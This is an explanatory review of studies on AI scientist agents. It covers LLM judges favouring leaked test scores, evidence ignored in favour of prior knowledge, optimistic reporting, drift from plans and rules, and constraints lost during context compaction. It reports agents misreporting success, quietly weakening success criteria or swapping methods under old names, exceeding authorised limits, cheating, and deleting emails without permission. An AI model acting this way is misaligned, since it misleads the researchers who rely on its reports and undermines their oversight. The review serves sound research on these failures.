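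Reporting only the best of several test scores overstates accuracy more when the test set is small. Suppose that five methods all have a true accuracy of 70%. On 100 test examples, each measured accuracy will typically be off by four or five percentage points, and the best of the five will score about 75% on average. On 10,000 examples, the best score will average only about half a point above the true accuracy. The overestimate also grows with the number of methods tried, and an AI scientist can try many.

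Both systems let an LLM judge decide which experiment to build on, and neither hides the test scores from it. To find out whether those scores affect the choice, Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments from the systems' logs. In each set, the experiments ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the order of only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A judge that ignored test scores would choose the same experiment as before.

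Each system made 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones:

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
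| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The test scores influenced both judges. The AI Scientist v2's judge never chose the worst of the five experiments when they had their original scores, but chose it about half the time when it had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's judge still most often chose the experiment with the best training and validation results.

This is the strongest evidence of bias among the four experiments, but it measures what the judges prefer, not how much the scores in finished papers are inflated. In an ordinary project the three sets of scores mostly agree, so a judge that looks at the wrong set will often still pick the same experiment. The harm is greatest when the test set is small or many candidates are nearly equal.

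Luo and colleagues tested only two systems, and they replaced the discontinued model that wrote the code in The AI Scientist v2 with OpenAI's o3-mini. But some agents running newer models in *Into the Unknown* also used held-out test data during development.

#### The press account and the developers' replies

Press reports described the findings in stronger terms. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which summarises an article in *Science*, Shah told a research integrity conference in Vancouver that the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. He said they also ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome.

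The preprint's claims are more cautious. It uses the word "fabricated" once, for datasets that The AI Scientist v2 made up when its research idea did not specify any. The systems ran programs on these data to obtain the scores, so the scores were not invented, although a paper that names the wrong dataset is also false. The only motive that the preprint quotes from the logs is speed, not disappointment with a result. The experiment with reversed scores demonstrates a preference for high test scores, but the preprint does not count how many papers left out worse runs.

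The developers did not dispute the findings. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that they were "worth taking seriously", and pointed out that such systems come with disclaimers that humans need to oversee every stage. Jeff Clune, a co-author of The AI Scientist v2, said that the team did not advocate publishing the output as it is. Both replies leave users to catch the problem, but a user who reads only the finished paper cannot see that the system switched datasets or discarded other results. Shah's team therefore wants these systems to log everything they try.

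### When prior knowledge overrides the data

An agent can choose its data and metrics fairly and still not base its conclusion on them. Models are trained on much of the scientific literature, so they can often predict what an analysis should find before running it. If the data match that prediction, nobody can tell from the answer whether the agent used the data.

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) separated the two by changing the data. They mainly used BAISBench, a set of multiple-choice questions based on published single-cell studies, which measure how active each gene is in thousands of individual cells. They found that a single calculation on the supplied data could decide 22 of its 193 questions. They dropped four of these because the data did not support the official answer, leaving 18.

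For every question, they made three altered versions of the data files. One only shuffled and renamed the data, so the answer should stay the same. Another removed the evidence for the correct answer, and the third reversed the evidence so that it supported a different option. Before running any agents, they specified the calculation that decides each question and repeated it on every altered file to confirm that the change had worked. After an agent in an early trial detected a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file, they also removed traces of the editing from the files.

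One question was about which gene identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1. In one version of the data, Zhang and Li removed the evidence by deleting this gene. In another, they reversed the evidence by swapping the gene's values with those of PAX7, a gene associated with muscle stem cells. When the gene was missing, an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 noted that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left". All 16 runs were correct with the original data. Only 5 switched to PAX7 when the values were swapped, and only 3 of those had also said that the data were insufficient when PECAM1 was missing.

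The main results come from Claude Code with three Claude models, each of which attempted every question three times without internet access. The agents scored 95% with the original data and 83% with no data at all, so the data added only 12 percentage points. Zhang and Li then calculated *evidence-grounded accuracy*, which credits an agent only if it answered correctly with the original data, changed its answer or said the data were insufficient when the evidence was missing, and switched to the newly supported option when the evidence was reversed. By this measure, accuracy was 41%.

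Random variation does not explain the drop, because shuffling and renaming the data left 98% of the answers unchanged, the same share as running an agent twice. The problem was not limited to Anthropic's models or software. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 33% and 35% in the company's Codex scaffold, and the biomedical agent Biomni scored 39%.

#### Is it wrong to rely on prior knowledge?

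Part of the gap comes from the multiple-choice format. If the data rule out three options, choosing the fourth is a sound inference even when its own evidence is missing. Roughly one in five correct answers fitted this pattern, and evidence-grounded accuracy does not count them. When Zhang and Li added an option saying that the data were insufficient, agents chose it in 57% of the runs with missing evidence and never with the original data. Many agents had evidently detected the missing evidence but had no option for reporting it in the original format.

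This excuse does not work when the data support another option. In those cases, the agents followed the evidence in only 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. They might have had good reason to keep it. For example, the gene RHO is active in rods, the light-sensitive cells used for night vision. When Zhang and Li changed the data to show it active in cones instead, Claude Sonnet 5 concluded that the RHO data looked wrongly labelled and answered "rods" from known biology. In a real laboratory, mixed-up labels would be the most likely explanation.

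But a careful scientist would report the conflict, and in most of the runs that kept the old answer, the agent did not mention one. Agents also followed reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cell types, only slightly more often (67% of the time), so their behaviour in general is hard to defend as reasonable suspicion of bad data. They were more candid when asked directly how well the data supported their answer. They claimed full support in only 13% of the runs that kept the old answer after a reversal, compared with 84% of those that followed the new evidence.

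The agents might also have failed to follow the data because they analysed it poorly. To check this, Zhang and Li replaced gene names with meaningless codes in the text and data of ten of the questions. The evidence stayed the same, but the agents could no longer recognise the genes. Their accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, about what guessing would give. With data it fell only from 94% to 91%, so they were able to do the analysis. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%.

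The agents that had resisted the reversed data could follow them once the names were hidden, which is strong evidence that prior knowledge had interfered. However, if prior knowledge were the whole explanation, agents should resist a reversal most on questions they can answer without data, and they followed the new evidence about as often on those questions (62% of runs) as on the others (57%). Hiding the names also removes other hints about what the genes do, so Zhang and Li call competition from prior knowledge an important explanation but not the only one.

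By contrast, the agents did respond to the evidence on four problems from GeneBench-Pro, a set of genetics tasks with artificial data, where they had little relevant knowledge to fall back on. Their answers changed with the data about as consistently as repeated runs on unchanged data agreed with each other. But their analysis was imprecise, and few answers were accurate enough to pass (42% for Claude Opus 5.5, 17% for Claude Sonnet 5 and none for Claude Haiku 4.5).

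More accurate agents were not more attentive to the evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 answered every BAISBench question correctly with the original data, but its evidence-grounded accuracy was only 31%. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 87% correctly with the original data, and its evidence-grounded accuracy was 56%. This pattern could be chance, since there were only six agents, and part of Haiku's advantage came from changing its answers without explanation when evidence was missing. Still, a model that knows more can answer more questions without examining the data.

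These were short exercises. A typical run on the original data took half a minute, and none of the agents had to write a paper. A longer project gives an agent more chances to notice a conflict, but also to explain it away. The 18 questions also have known answers, whereas research is supposed to produce new ones. If the bias carries over to research, it is more worrying there, because an agent that falls back on established knowledge will be least reliable when the data contradict it.

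### Optimistic reporting

The third bias is that agents overstate their results when they report them. Throughout their four projects, Trehan and Chopra saw agents declare success despite clear failures. In their summaries, the agents picked out positive indicators and ignored fundamental problems, such as degenerate output. When Claude Code wrote up the experiments, it would call the work "the first ever paper" in its field or claim "seminal contributions", whatever the results were.

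Overly optimistic results at one stage also affected the next. Trehan and Chopra traced many of the false claims of success to the evaluation agent, which relied on the coding agent's reports instead of examining the raw logs. If the coding agent reported a failed run as a success, the evaluation agent had no independent evidence of the failure. They recommend that evaluators work from the raw output.

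Trehan and Chopra suggest that a deeper cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards a model for answers people prefer. They believe it teaches models to be agreeable and therefore to interpret weak evidence positively. This is conjecture, since they did not compare models with and without such training. Their own account of the reports also contains a simpler explanation for some of the cases. Models may also learn to present any result as an achievement from the papers they are trained on. Trehan and Chopra's examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

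#### Agents that gave up attractive claims

Kirgis and colleagues found almost the opposite of what many of their collaborators had predicted. Before the experiments, they asked collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy what the agents would do. Seven of the eleven who answered expected the agents to cherry-pick results or keep analysing the data until something looked significant. Four expected the agents to misreport an experiment or lie about its success.

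The agents started with attractive claims and abandoned them when the evidence turned out to be weak. The agent studying personas had planned to report that traits carried over to behaviour it had not trained, but dropped this claim after an early test found no effect. Later it gave a rival method the same training budget as its own method, and the comparison overturned the paper's main claim. It spent some of its last hours on a nine-hour test of a new method and recorded that it failed. When the other project was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding.

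The two studies differ in too many ways to show what made the agents more honest. Kirgis and colleagues used a newer model with far more time and money, and their scaffold included a critical AI reviewer that would probably have challenged exaggerated claims. Trehan and Chopra's agents worked mostly from each other's reports.

A paper with a negative result can still be biased. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, wrote that its results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices", even though Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Both can be true, because an agent can openly report every experiment and still have chosen its traits and measures for poor reasons. The other paper's claim of a general impossibility was also an overstatement, though a pessimistic one.

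Some of the collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to *reward hacking*, satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended work. The agents had to submit a paper, and they could write one about a failed idea without discovering anything more. Kirgis and colleagues defined reward hacking more narrowly, as winning a high score by deception, with a marketable claim that the agent's evidence did not support. Their finding is therefore evidence against the agents dishonestly overstating their results in these runs, but it does not rule out that they took the easiest route to a finished paper.

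### Bias inherited from the literature

Scientists publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones, and AI scientist systems learn from published work. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that these systems will therefore amplify this *publication bias*. A system searches for papers, finds mostly positive results, and combines them into a confident account, which is then reviewed by an automated reviewer that favors confidence. If the system's own papers are added to the literature, the next system starts from an even more distorted record.

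Rough measurements support the first part of this argument. Chauhan defines the *null result gap* as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or hold up when others repeat the study. In a project that repeated 100 psychology studies, about 36% of the results held up. If the literature presents about 92% of its hypotheses as successful, the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. This is an approximation, because a failed replication does not prove that the original hypothesis was false.

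The claim that AI scientists enlarge the gap rests on estimates, not measurements of such systems. Chauhan assigns a multiplier to each stage (1.4 for finding papers, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for automated review) and multiplies them to get an amplification of about 2.18. Chauhan based these values loosely on research into publication, summaries and LLM judges, and acknowledges that nobody has measured them in a working AI scientist. Lower values give a smaller amplification, such as 1.52, but the model cannot produce a reduction because it requires every multiplier to be at least 1. It therefore assumes that no stage corrects the bias, which an experiment would have to test. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied wrote up negative results even though they had learned from the same lopsided literature.

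## Why do agents depart from the plans and instructions they are given?

A research plan protects against biased results only if the agent carries it out. Developers also give agents rules about software, deadlines, reviews and format, usually in text files that the scaffold adds to the context. Agents depart from both. A *training-data default* is a familiar library, dataset or method that the agent uses even though its instructions specify another. In *implementation drift*, the agent runs into difficulties and replaces the planned method, step by step, with a simpler one. In *instruction drift*, the agent stops following explicit rules as the run goes on.

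### Familiar tools instead of the specified ones

The coding agent that Trehan and Chopra used, Claude Code, ran its experiments on Modal, a service that rents out computers. Although the agent had current documentation and a plan that explained how to use Modal, it kept using an outdated command for making local files available there, and it looked for data on the local machine instead of in Modal's storage.

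In the Hanabi project, the agent's instructions were to search for the latest version of the game software. The agent skipped the search and installed an old, unmaintained DeepMind library. Trehan and Chopra told it to use an alternative, but when an unrelated error came up, it attributed the error to the new library and went back to the old one.

The jailbreak project used part of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing safety training. Each request in that part comes with background text in a separate field. The agent assumed the data had the usual "prompt" and "response" columns and at first ignored the background. This did not make the project fail, but such a mistake can go unnoticed because a program can run without the extra field and still produce a score.

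Trehan and Chopra presume that memorized patterns override the instructions. This is plausible, since a model may have seen the old command many times in training and the new one only in the documentation it was given. But they did not test it, and the HarmBench mistake would look the same if the agent had not opened the file. Models do often use outdated commands in ordinary programming tasks. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites an earlier study of eight Python libraries that found rates of 25% to 38%.

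Trehan and Chopra kept the names of libraries and datasets out of the early planning documents so that the agents would not settle on outdated ones, and supplied the documentation only when the coding agent was about to need it. The agent still often blamed errors on the library imports and went back to the versions it knew from training.

*AGON* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) reports similar behaviour in a system that runs many research projects in parallel, with separate agents for planning, coding and auditing. In one case, the coding agent repeatedly failed to set up a model, although a manual explained exactly how to do it. It succeeded immediately when a person ordered it to read the manual. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a direct order can work when a document in the project folder does not.

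A scaffold can also enforce the use of documentation. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes one that identifies the libraries a program needs, retrieves their current documentation, and repeatedly checks the code against it. This reduced library errors by up to 54.6%, so at best almost half remained. In *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a test of whether models can write code for a particular library version, a coding assistant that could search the internet still failed to use the right command for a standard mathematical function.

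### How a planned method becomes a simpler one

WM-1, one of Trehan and Chopra's failed world-model projects, was meant to combine two published systems. STORM learns a world model that can predict several possible outcomes of an action. Differentiable tree search chooses an action by exploring a tree of possible futures, and training can adjust every part of that search based on how good the final plan was. The new idea was to train the world model and the planner together, so that the model would become most accurate about the outcomes that matter for decisions. On slippery ice beside a pit, for example, the planner would learn to allow for the small chance of sliding in.

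Outside researchers warned that this would be difficult to program and expensive to run. The planning agents nevertheless recommended it for a single graphics processor with a limit of six hours. The experiment then went wrong in stages:

1. The components did not fit together. Claude Code had simplified the calculation that updates the model's internal state during planning, and later recognised that its version was mathematically incorrect.
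2. The planner could handle only one situation at a time, but the training program gave it whole batches. This caused errors and multiplied the amount of computation.
3. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of the required steps. The plan also allowed searches of up to 50,000 steps, and the runs hit Modal's time limits.
4. Claude Code treated the slowness as an error that called for a different method. It rewrote the program as a standard *actor-critic* system, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how well they will turn out. The tree search was gone.

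Claude Code justified the change by saying that it kept the idea of "joint optimization" and was "vastly more efficient". This is partly true, since some joint training remained. The agent was also right that the program could not finish as it stood, because at 1% an hour it would have needed more than 100 hours. But it removed one of the two things the experiment was supposed to combine, when it could have fixed the batching, shortened the searches or reported that the plan did not fit the budget.

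The method kept its old name, so readers would have credited its results to tree search. The evaluation agent called the name a misnomer. It judged the new method pragmatic and technically sound, but also a significant deviation that the project should document.

In the other failed world-model project, WM-2, one departure led to several more. The instructions called for a baseline that followed modern machine learning practice. Claude Code took this as a reason to rewrite Dreamer in PyTorch instead of the original's TensorFlow (both are toolkits for building neural networks). Trehan and Chopra regard this choice as a default learned from training data, but the instruction was vague enough to permit it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a study of how earlier context can pressure agents to depart from their goals, likewise warns that drift is more likely when prompts leave out relevant constraints.

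The PyTorch version did not work for the kind of control task the project needed. It also produced images of 31 by 31 pixels and then 79 by 79 instead of 64 by 64, so the agent switched to another technique for generating them. The agent used zeros in place of rewards, which left one network with nothing to learn and made another's training unstable. It also added a command that cut the training signal between the image-recognition features and the part of the world model that was supposed to learn from them. As a result, the program no longer tested the project's main idea, which was to learn from those features.

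Trehan and Chopra describe this sequence as progressive simplification, but several of the steps look more like ordinary bugs. Tests can catch a bug because the program gives a wrong result, but a simpler method may work and pass every test, so somebody has to compare it with the plan.

A single comparison early in the run may not be enough to detect departures from a plan. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared how closely successful and failed runs kept to a standard sequence of tool calls. The two groups did not differ significantly after 10%, 25% or even 50% of the run. A difference appeared later, and each departure made the next more likely. The agents had not been told to follow the standard sequence, so the parallel with research projects is loose, but WM-2 shows departures accumulating in a similar way.

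Trehan and Chopra responded to implementation drift by having the agent write, check and test its code before running the experiment. They also began preparing several hypotheses for each project, so that one failed experiment would not end it. The jailbreak project began with five hypotheses and produced a paper, but it was also the easiest of the four projects, so its success is weak evidence for either remedy. Extra hypotheses allow a project to continue after a failure, but they don't stop the agent from changing the method. The instruction to test code first was in the same files that the agent ignored at other times.

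Sun and colleagues consider implementation drift fixable by a loop in which one agent criticizes another's work. In their system, the coding agent would substitute a simpler method without telling the scientist agent, which plans the experiments and interprets the results. Sometimes the standard of success changed. In one case, the success rate rose from zero to 100% because the system had weakened the criterion without reporting it. The developers base these judgements on their own use of the system and give no counts. Their description of implementation drift also closely resembles Trehan and Chopra's, including the training loop that times out, so it is unclear how much independent evidence it adds.

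### Rules that agents acknowledge and then break

Kirgis and colleagues saw instruction drift in both of their six-day projects. In trial runs, agents had committed to an approach too early, so the team required agents to explore for 48 hours before writing. A subagent could lift this restriction if it judged the exploration sufficient.

The rule did not solve the problem. The agent studying personas planned to compare three methods, but it ignored the other two after getting some positive results with the first. The agent studying tabular models committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned. Both agents tried their most ambitious ideas first and soon dropped them, so stopping early left them with their least interesting ones.

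Other rules concerned reviews and length. Each agent had one paid review, worth $60, from the strongest outside AI reviewing tool, but only one agent used it. Both papers had abstracts over the limit. Their text also ran onto a tenth page, which would have disqualified them from the conference but was easy to fix.

Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents acknowledged the rules on exploration early on but later ignored them, and suspect that the instructions lost their effect during compaction. This could plausibly explain why an agent broke a page limit at the end of a long project. It is less convincing for the persona agent, which stopped exploring after only five hours.

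In the team's rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol, the scaffold put nearly all the instructions in a single file that the agent read on every turn. The draft still had badly formatted figures and no appendices. The agent may have done poor work rather than forgotten the instructions, but repeating them did not ensure a properly finished paper.

### Measurements of instruction following

These cases have no comparison group and give little idea of how often agents break rules in general. Larger studies of coding agents give a better idea. Those agents work on software projects rather than research, but they use the same kind of instruction files.

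*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 100 programming projects. In each project, a user asks for a piece of software and then adds or changes requirements over an average of seven turns. A policy file contains further rules that apply throughout. The average project has 91 constraints, such as those on file names, comment length, the order of work and keeping a change log. Scripts check the constraints that a program can verify, and agents acting as judges check the rest.

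The best model, GLM-5.2, broke about 20% of the constraints. Some of the researchers work for its developer, Zhipu, so the ranking deserves caution, but that failure rate is high regardless of rank. Most models met all the constraints in fewer than 10% of turns. Even an agent that meets most constraints will rarely meet all of them, because a turn has 13 on average. An agent with an 80% chance of meeting each one independently would meet all 13 only about 5% of the time.

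All the models became less compliant as the project went on. This supports the idea of instruction drift, but the software also grew and the requirements changed, so forgetting may not be the only cause. The models followed rules in the policy file better than those in the user's messages, which is encouraging for AI scientist systems that keep their rules in such files. They were good at isolated rules, such as where to put a file, but had more trouble with exact quantities, multi-step procedures and consistency across a whole project. Research protocols contain many requirements of these kinds, such as using the same settings in every comparison and repeating each experiment with five random seeds.

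Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied real software projects. They collected 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 sets of code changes agents made under them, and wrote scripts to check whether the changes complied. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and instructions they never followed.

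The split suggests that compliance depends heavily on the instruction itself, because if agents forgot rules at random, most instructions would fall somewhere in between. Compliance also differed between types of instruction and between agents. However, the scripts check only the result, so they count an agent as following an instruction even if its usual habits just happen to match it. In a controlled study that Voria and colleagues cite, agents used tools named in the instruction file far more often than tools that were not, which is stronger evidence that these files have an effect.

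Running an agent again may not stop it from exceeding its authority. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined whether agents stay within their authorised limits during tasks with many steps. Three of the models exceeded those limits in more than half of their runs. On tasks where one of these models exceeded its limits at least once in four attempts, it did so in 83% to 86% of attempts on average, so the violations were mostly a stable response to the task rather than chance.

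A small experiment in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) suggests that the scaffold can help an agent keep to its plan by storing the plan outside the model. An agent playing a puzzle game never abandoned its plan when it had an external record of its commitments, but did so at essentially every opportunity without one. However, the experiment covered only one game with three runs per condition, and one of the runs without the record produced no usable measurement.

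### When changing the plan is good research

Researchers often change their plans, and an agent that stuck to an impossible one would waste its budget. Kirgis and colleagues criticised their agents for sticking with failing approaches. Lee and colleagues accept that reducing the scope of research can be reasonable, but they object when an agent does so without authorisation, because the scientist asked for a particular piece of work. In 120 of their 135 submissions, the agent failed to meet requirements on method or protocol, though some of these failures may be oversights rather than decisions.

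Whether a change is acceptable depends mainly on who approved it and whether the reader can find out about it. Trehan and Chopra's jailbreak project did well on both counts. Changing the idea after the detector failed was the revision agent's job, and the paper's abstract reports both the original expectation and the failure. However, the first of the seven new hypotheses, that the detector would do worse than simpler methods, partly restated the first experiment's result, so the data from that experiment could not count as a new test of it, even though the change was disclosed.

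In WM-1, the coding agent dropped the tree search without authorisation. It recorded the new strategy in its log but kept the method's old name, so someone who read only the results would not have known about the change. In the Hanabi project, the instructions required the whole program to fit in one file, and the agent wrote a stripped-down version with a comment that it was "not expected to reach impressive Hanabi scores". The comment was honest, but few readers of a paper look for such warnings in the code.

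Not every change needs approval. In WM-2, switching to another technique for generating images of the right size was ordinary engineering, but cutting the training signal changed what the experiment tested.

Agents can often report their work accurately when the task is short. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared what coding agents did in small projects with what they said they did. It checked whether agents claimed to have passed tests they never ran, failed to mention a destructive command, or changed files and said almost nothing. Most of the 14 configurations never did any of these in 18 runs, but Gemini CLI did in five and Claude Code in two. In *Into the Unknown*, where the projects were much longer, half contained false claims of completed work. The two studies used different measures, but a long project gives an agent more to keep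 track of and more chances to misreport it.

Requiring approval for changes can also cause delays. The system that Sun and colleagues built can message a person when it faces a major scientific decision. They describe it losing a night of computing time while it waited for an unnecessary decision. A plan could reduce such delays by stating which changes the agent may make on its own, such as fixing an image size, and which need permission, such as replacing the method under test.

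## What do agents lose track of in long projects?

An agent can follow a plan only while it has access to it, and a project that lasts for days produces far more text than fits in the context window. Models use older material less reliably as the text grows, so an agent can overlook information even before the window is full. The scaffold can also drop information when it replaces the text with a summary, or the information can sit in a file that the agent never reopens.

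### How information drops out of use

Models become less accurate as their input gets longer, even if everything they need is still in it. Researchers call this effect *context rot*. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking the summaries that agents rely on, cites declines of 13.9% to 85% from work by Du and colleagues in 2025. That range is too wide to predict how much accuracy a particular model will lose in a research project.

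Compaction keeps the context window from overflowing by replacing earlier content with a summary. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), information missing from the summary no longer reaches the model unless the agent finds it somewhere else, such as in a file. The scaffold typically prompts the model to write the summary when the window is almost full. *RECAP* (2026), which trains agents to work with compaction, prompts the model for a handoff note to another agent that covers progress, key decisions, constraints and next steps.

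Better summaries reduce this loss but cannot rule it out. *KVMem* (2026) argues that because a summary is shorter than the history it replaces, two different histories can have the same summary. The model then cannot answer questions about details in which they differ from the summary alone. For example, suppose a baseline was trained with a learning rate of 0.001 in one project and 0.0003 in another, and both summaries say only that the baseline is finished. An agent that later has to train a new method under the same conditions cannot tell which value to use. To prevent this, the summarizer would have to know in advance which details will matter.

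An agent working from a summary of its earlier context may not notice what the summary left out. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that errors in a summary can't be detected from the summary alone, and a missing rule leaves no sign that it existed.

Small losses add up over many compactions. Suppose each compaction has a 95% chance of keeping a given rule, independently of the other compactions, and a lost rule never returns. The rule then has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of surviving 20 compactions.

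### What went missing in research projects

Most accounts of memory loss in AI scientist systems come from developers describing their own systems, without counts.

In the four projects by Trehan and Chopra, agents lost track of decisions, settings and finished work as sessions went on, and sometimes repeated work. This was most noticeable with baselines, which have many hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training). The coding agent made up values while writing the code instead of taking them from the plan, and Trehan and Chopra found it hard to tell under which conditions an experiment had run. The agent also misremembered functions from the start of the project and called them with the wrong inputs. That kind of error often crashes the program, which alerts the agent, but a wrong learning rate usually doesn't, so an unfair comparison may look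 fair.

When outlining the paper, the agent relied on recent files and results and neglected the earliest versions of the idea and hypotheses. The resulting paper read like a list of experiments with no motivation. Compaction does not explain this well, because the early files were still in the project folder and each agent's prompt listed the available files. The agent had to choose which files to open, and it skipped the ones that explained the project's purpose.

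Sun and colleagues report that their system, AGON, scattered its files across several servers and folders without a central index, then trained on outdated data because it could not tell which version of a file was current. In another case, the scientist agent concluded that finished evaluations had never run because it read only the overview table, which was missing their results. Some analyses mixed data from different versions of the experimental protocol, which is one source of wrong numbers in papers. Even after a person tidied the files, the writing stage picked the wrong ones until that person gave it the exact paths. The system also lost human instructions when it updated the file that recorded the project's state.

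Sun and colleagues also report invented hyperparameters and a paper that reads like a list of experiments, but here too their wording closely follows Trehan and Chopra's. Sun and colleagues' examples of disorganised files are their own.

A system can also store a lesson and never use it. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026) describes this problem in early versions of Sibyl, a system that divides research among agents such as a planner, an experimenter, a critic and a writer. Useful findings remained in files but did not reliably change what the agents did next. For example, a pilot experiment may expose a broken metric, but the planner relies on it again because the lesson never reached it. A longer context window would not help, because the scaffold must first put the lesson into the right agent's context.

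Kirgis and colleagues adapted the scaffold for their study, which is not a developer's account of a finished product. From their reading of the logs, they attributed some of the broken rules in their six-day projects to compaction, but they did not measure its effect. A software bug provides a rough check on how much lost context matters. It crashed the session 14 times in the project on tabular models and five times in the one on personas. Each crash wiped out the accumulated context, and the scaffold then started a new session and pointed the agent to its project files. Despite the different number of restarts, the papers were similarly poor and failed in similar ways. Two projects on different questions cannot settle the matter, but the files were evidently enough to keep the work going.

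### How much does compaction lose?

Controlled experiments show the size of the problem more clearly. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) varied when and how compaction happened while keeping the same open-source scaffold, OpenCode. They ran four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on three kinds of long tasks: reproducing machine learning papers, rebuilding a program without its source code, and training a small language model to do well on a test.

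The instructions for rebuilding a program contained three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, use the internet, or base its version on the original. These rules appeared only in the first message, so after a compaction they remained in the context only if the summary repeated them. The prompt for the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Salle and colleagues then had another model check which rules were missing:

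| Compaction | Rules missing from the summary, out of 3 | Share of rules still present |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% |

The loss is much faster at first than in the illustration above, but then slows down. If every compaction kept 69% of the remaining rules, less than 3% would be left after ten. One likely reason for the slowdown is that the averages combine very different models. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, and 80% of its summaries left out all three. GPT-5.4 left out an average of 1.76 rules and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51.

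These losses hardly affected task scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, did equally well whether compaction happened at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Only GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest model, clearly did worse with frequent compaction. Its score for reproducing papers was 0.38 with compaction at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its own code and results, but the rules existed only in the context. The study covered just a few tasks of each kind, with two runs per configuration, so it could have missed small effects.

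The agents that cheated in this experiment had begun before the first compaction, so lost rules did not start the cheating. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may even have caused the rules to be lost, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to repeat it in a summary. The explanation that Kirgis and colleagues gave for their agents' behaviour calls for the same caution, since a rule can be both missing from the context and broken without one having caused the other.

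Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. Users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction, and the next summary lost 19% of them. It lost only 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. LLM judges made these classifications, and a different judge put the overall loss at 24.5%. This pattern is a problem for research because many important research instructions concern the method, such as leaving the test set alone until the end.

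#### When a lost rule changes behaviour

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Lost in Context Compaction* that losing a rule during compaction can change what an agent does. They told an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it received a message to continue that did not give permission to delete, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

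The summary had dropped the rule in 28 of the 30 sessions where the agent deleted emails. In total, 75 summaries lacked the rule. The agent deleted emails in about 37% of those sessions, compared with 8% of the sessions whose summaries kept it. When the researchers repeated the rule after compaction, using the same summaries, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Much of the harm therefore came from the missing rule, but the agent sometimes ignored the rule even when it was in the context.

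The researchers also inserted 15 constraints into long records of chats, tool use and online research, then compacted the records with several methods. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived. This is far worse than the 81% in the real coding sessions, but the test was harder. Most of the models were small ones with public weights, and each constraint was added artificially and normally appeared only once, at the beginning. Constraints that had arisen naturally in coding projects survived somewhat more often, though no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

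How many constraints survived also depended on the length of the text. In the records of tool use, the better methods kept about 90% at 10,000 tokens but far fewer at 100,000. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) likewise reports that the length and content of summaries become less stable as the context grows, which makes it hard to predict what they will leave out. Compacting earlier would keep each text short but require more compactions, each of which risks losing information.

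### Do files and logs solve the problem?

The obvious remedy is to keep important information outside the context window. Trehan and Chopra put their experimental settings in a configuration file and made it a permanent part of the task prompts. They also had Claude Code end each session by logging its completed work, its decisions and the reasons for them, and the files it had changed. They report that the logs helped with memory, but that the agent still sometimes ignored the instructions about the configuration file.

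The logs also created a new problem because somebody had to manage them as they grew, along with the increasing number of files the agents produced. The instructions required a new entry every session and did not allow the agent to delete or summarise old ones, so the logs could only get longer. A complete record eventually becomes too long to read at every step, so the agent has to choose which parts to read or work from a summary, and it can miss the same details as before.

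AGON used outdated data even though it had a file for the current state of each experiment, another for lessons and a third for the history. An agent needs to know which file is current as well as where the files are. AGON's developers think a standing instruction from a person can fix the clutter, and they also want the system to track where each result came from.

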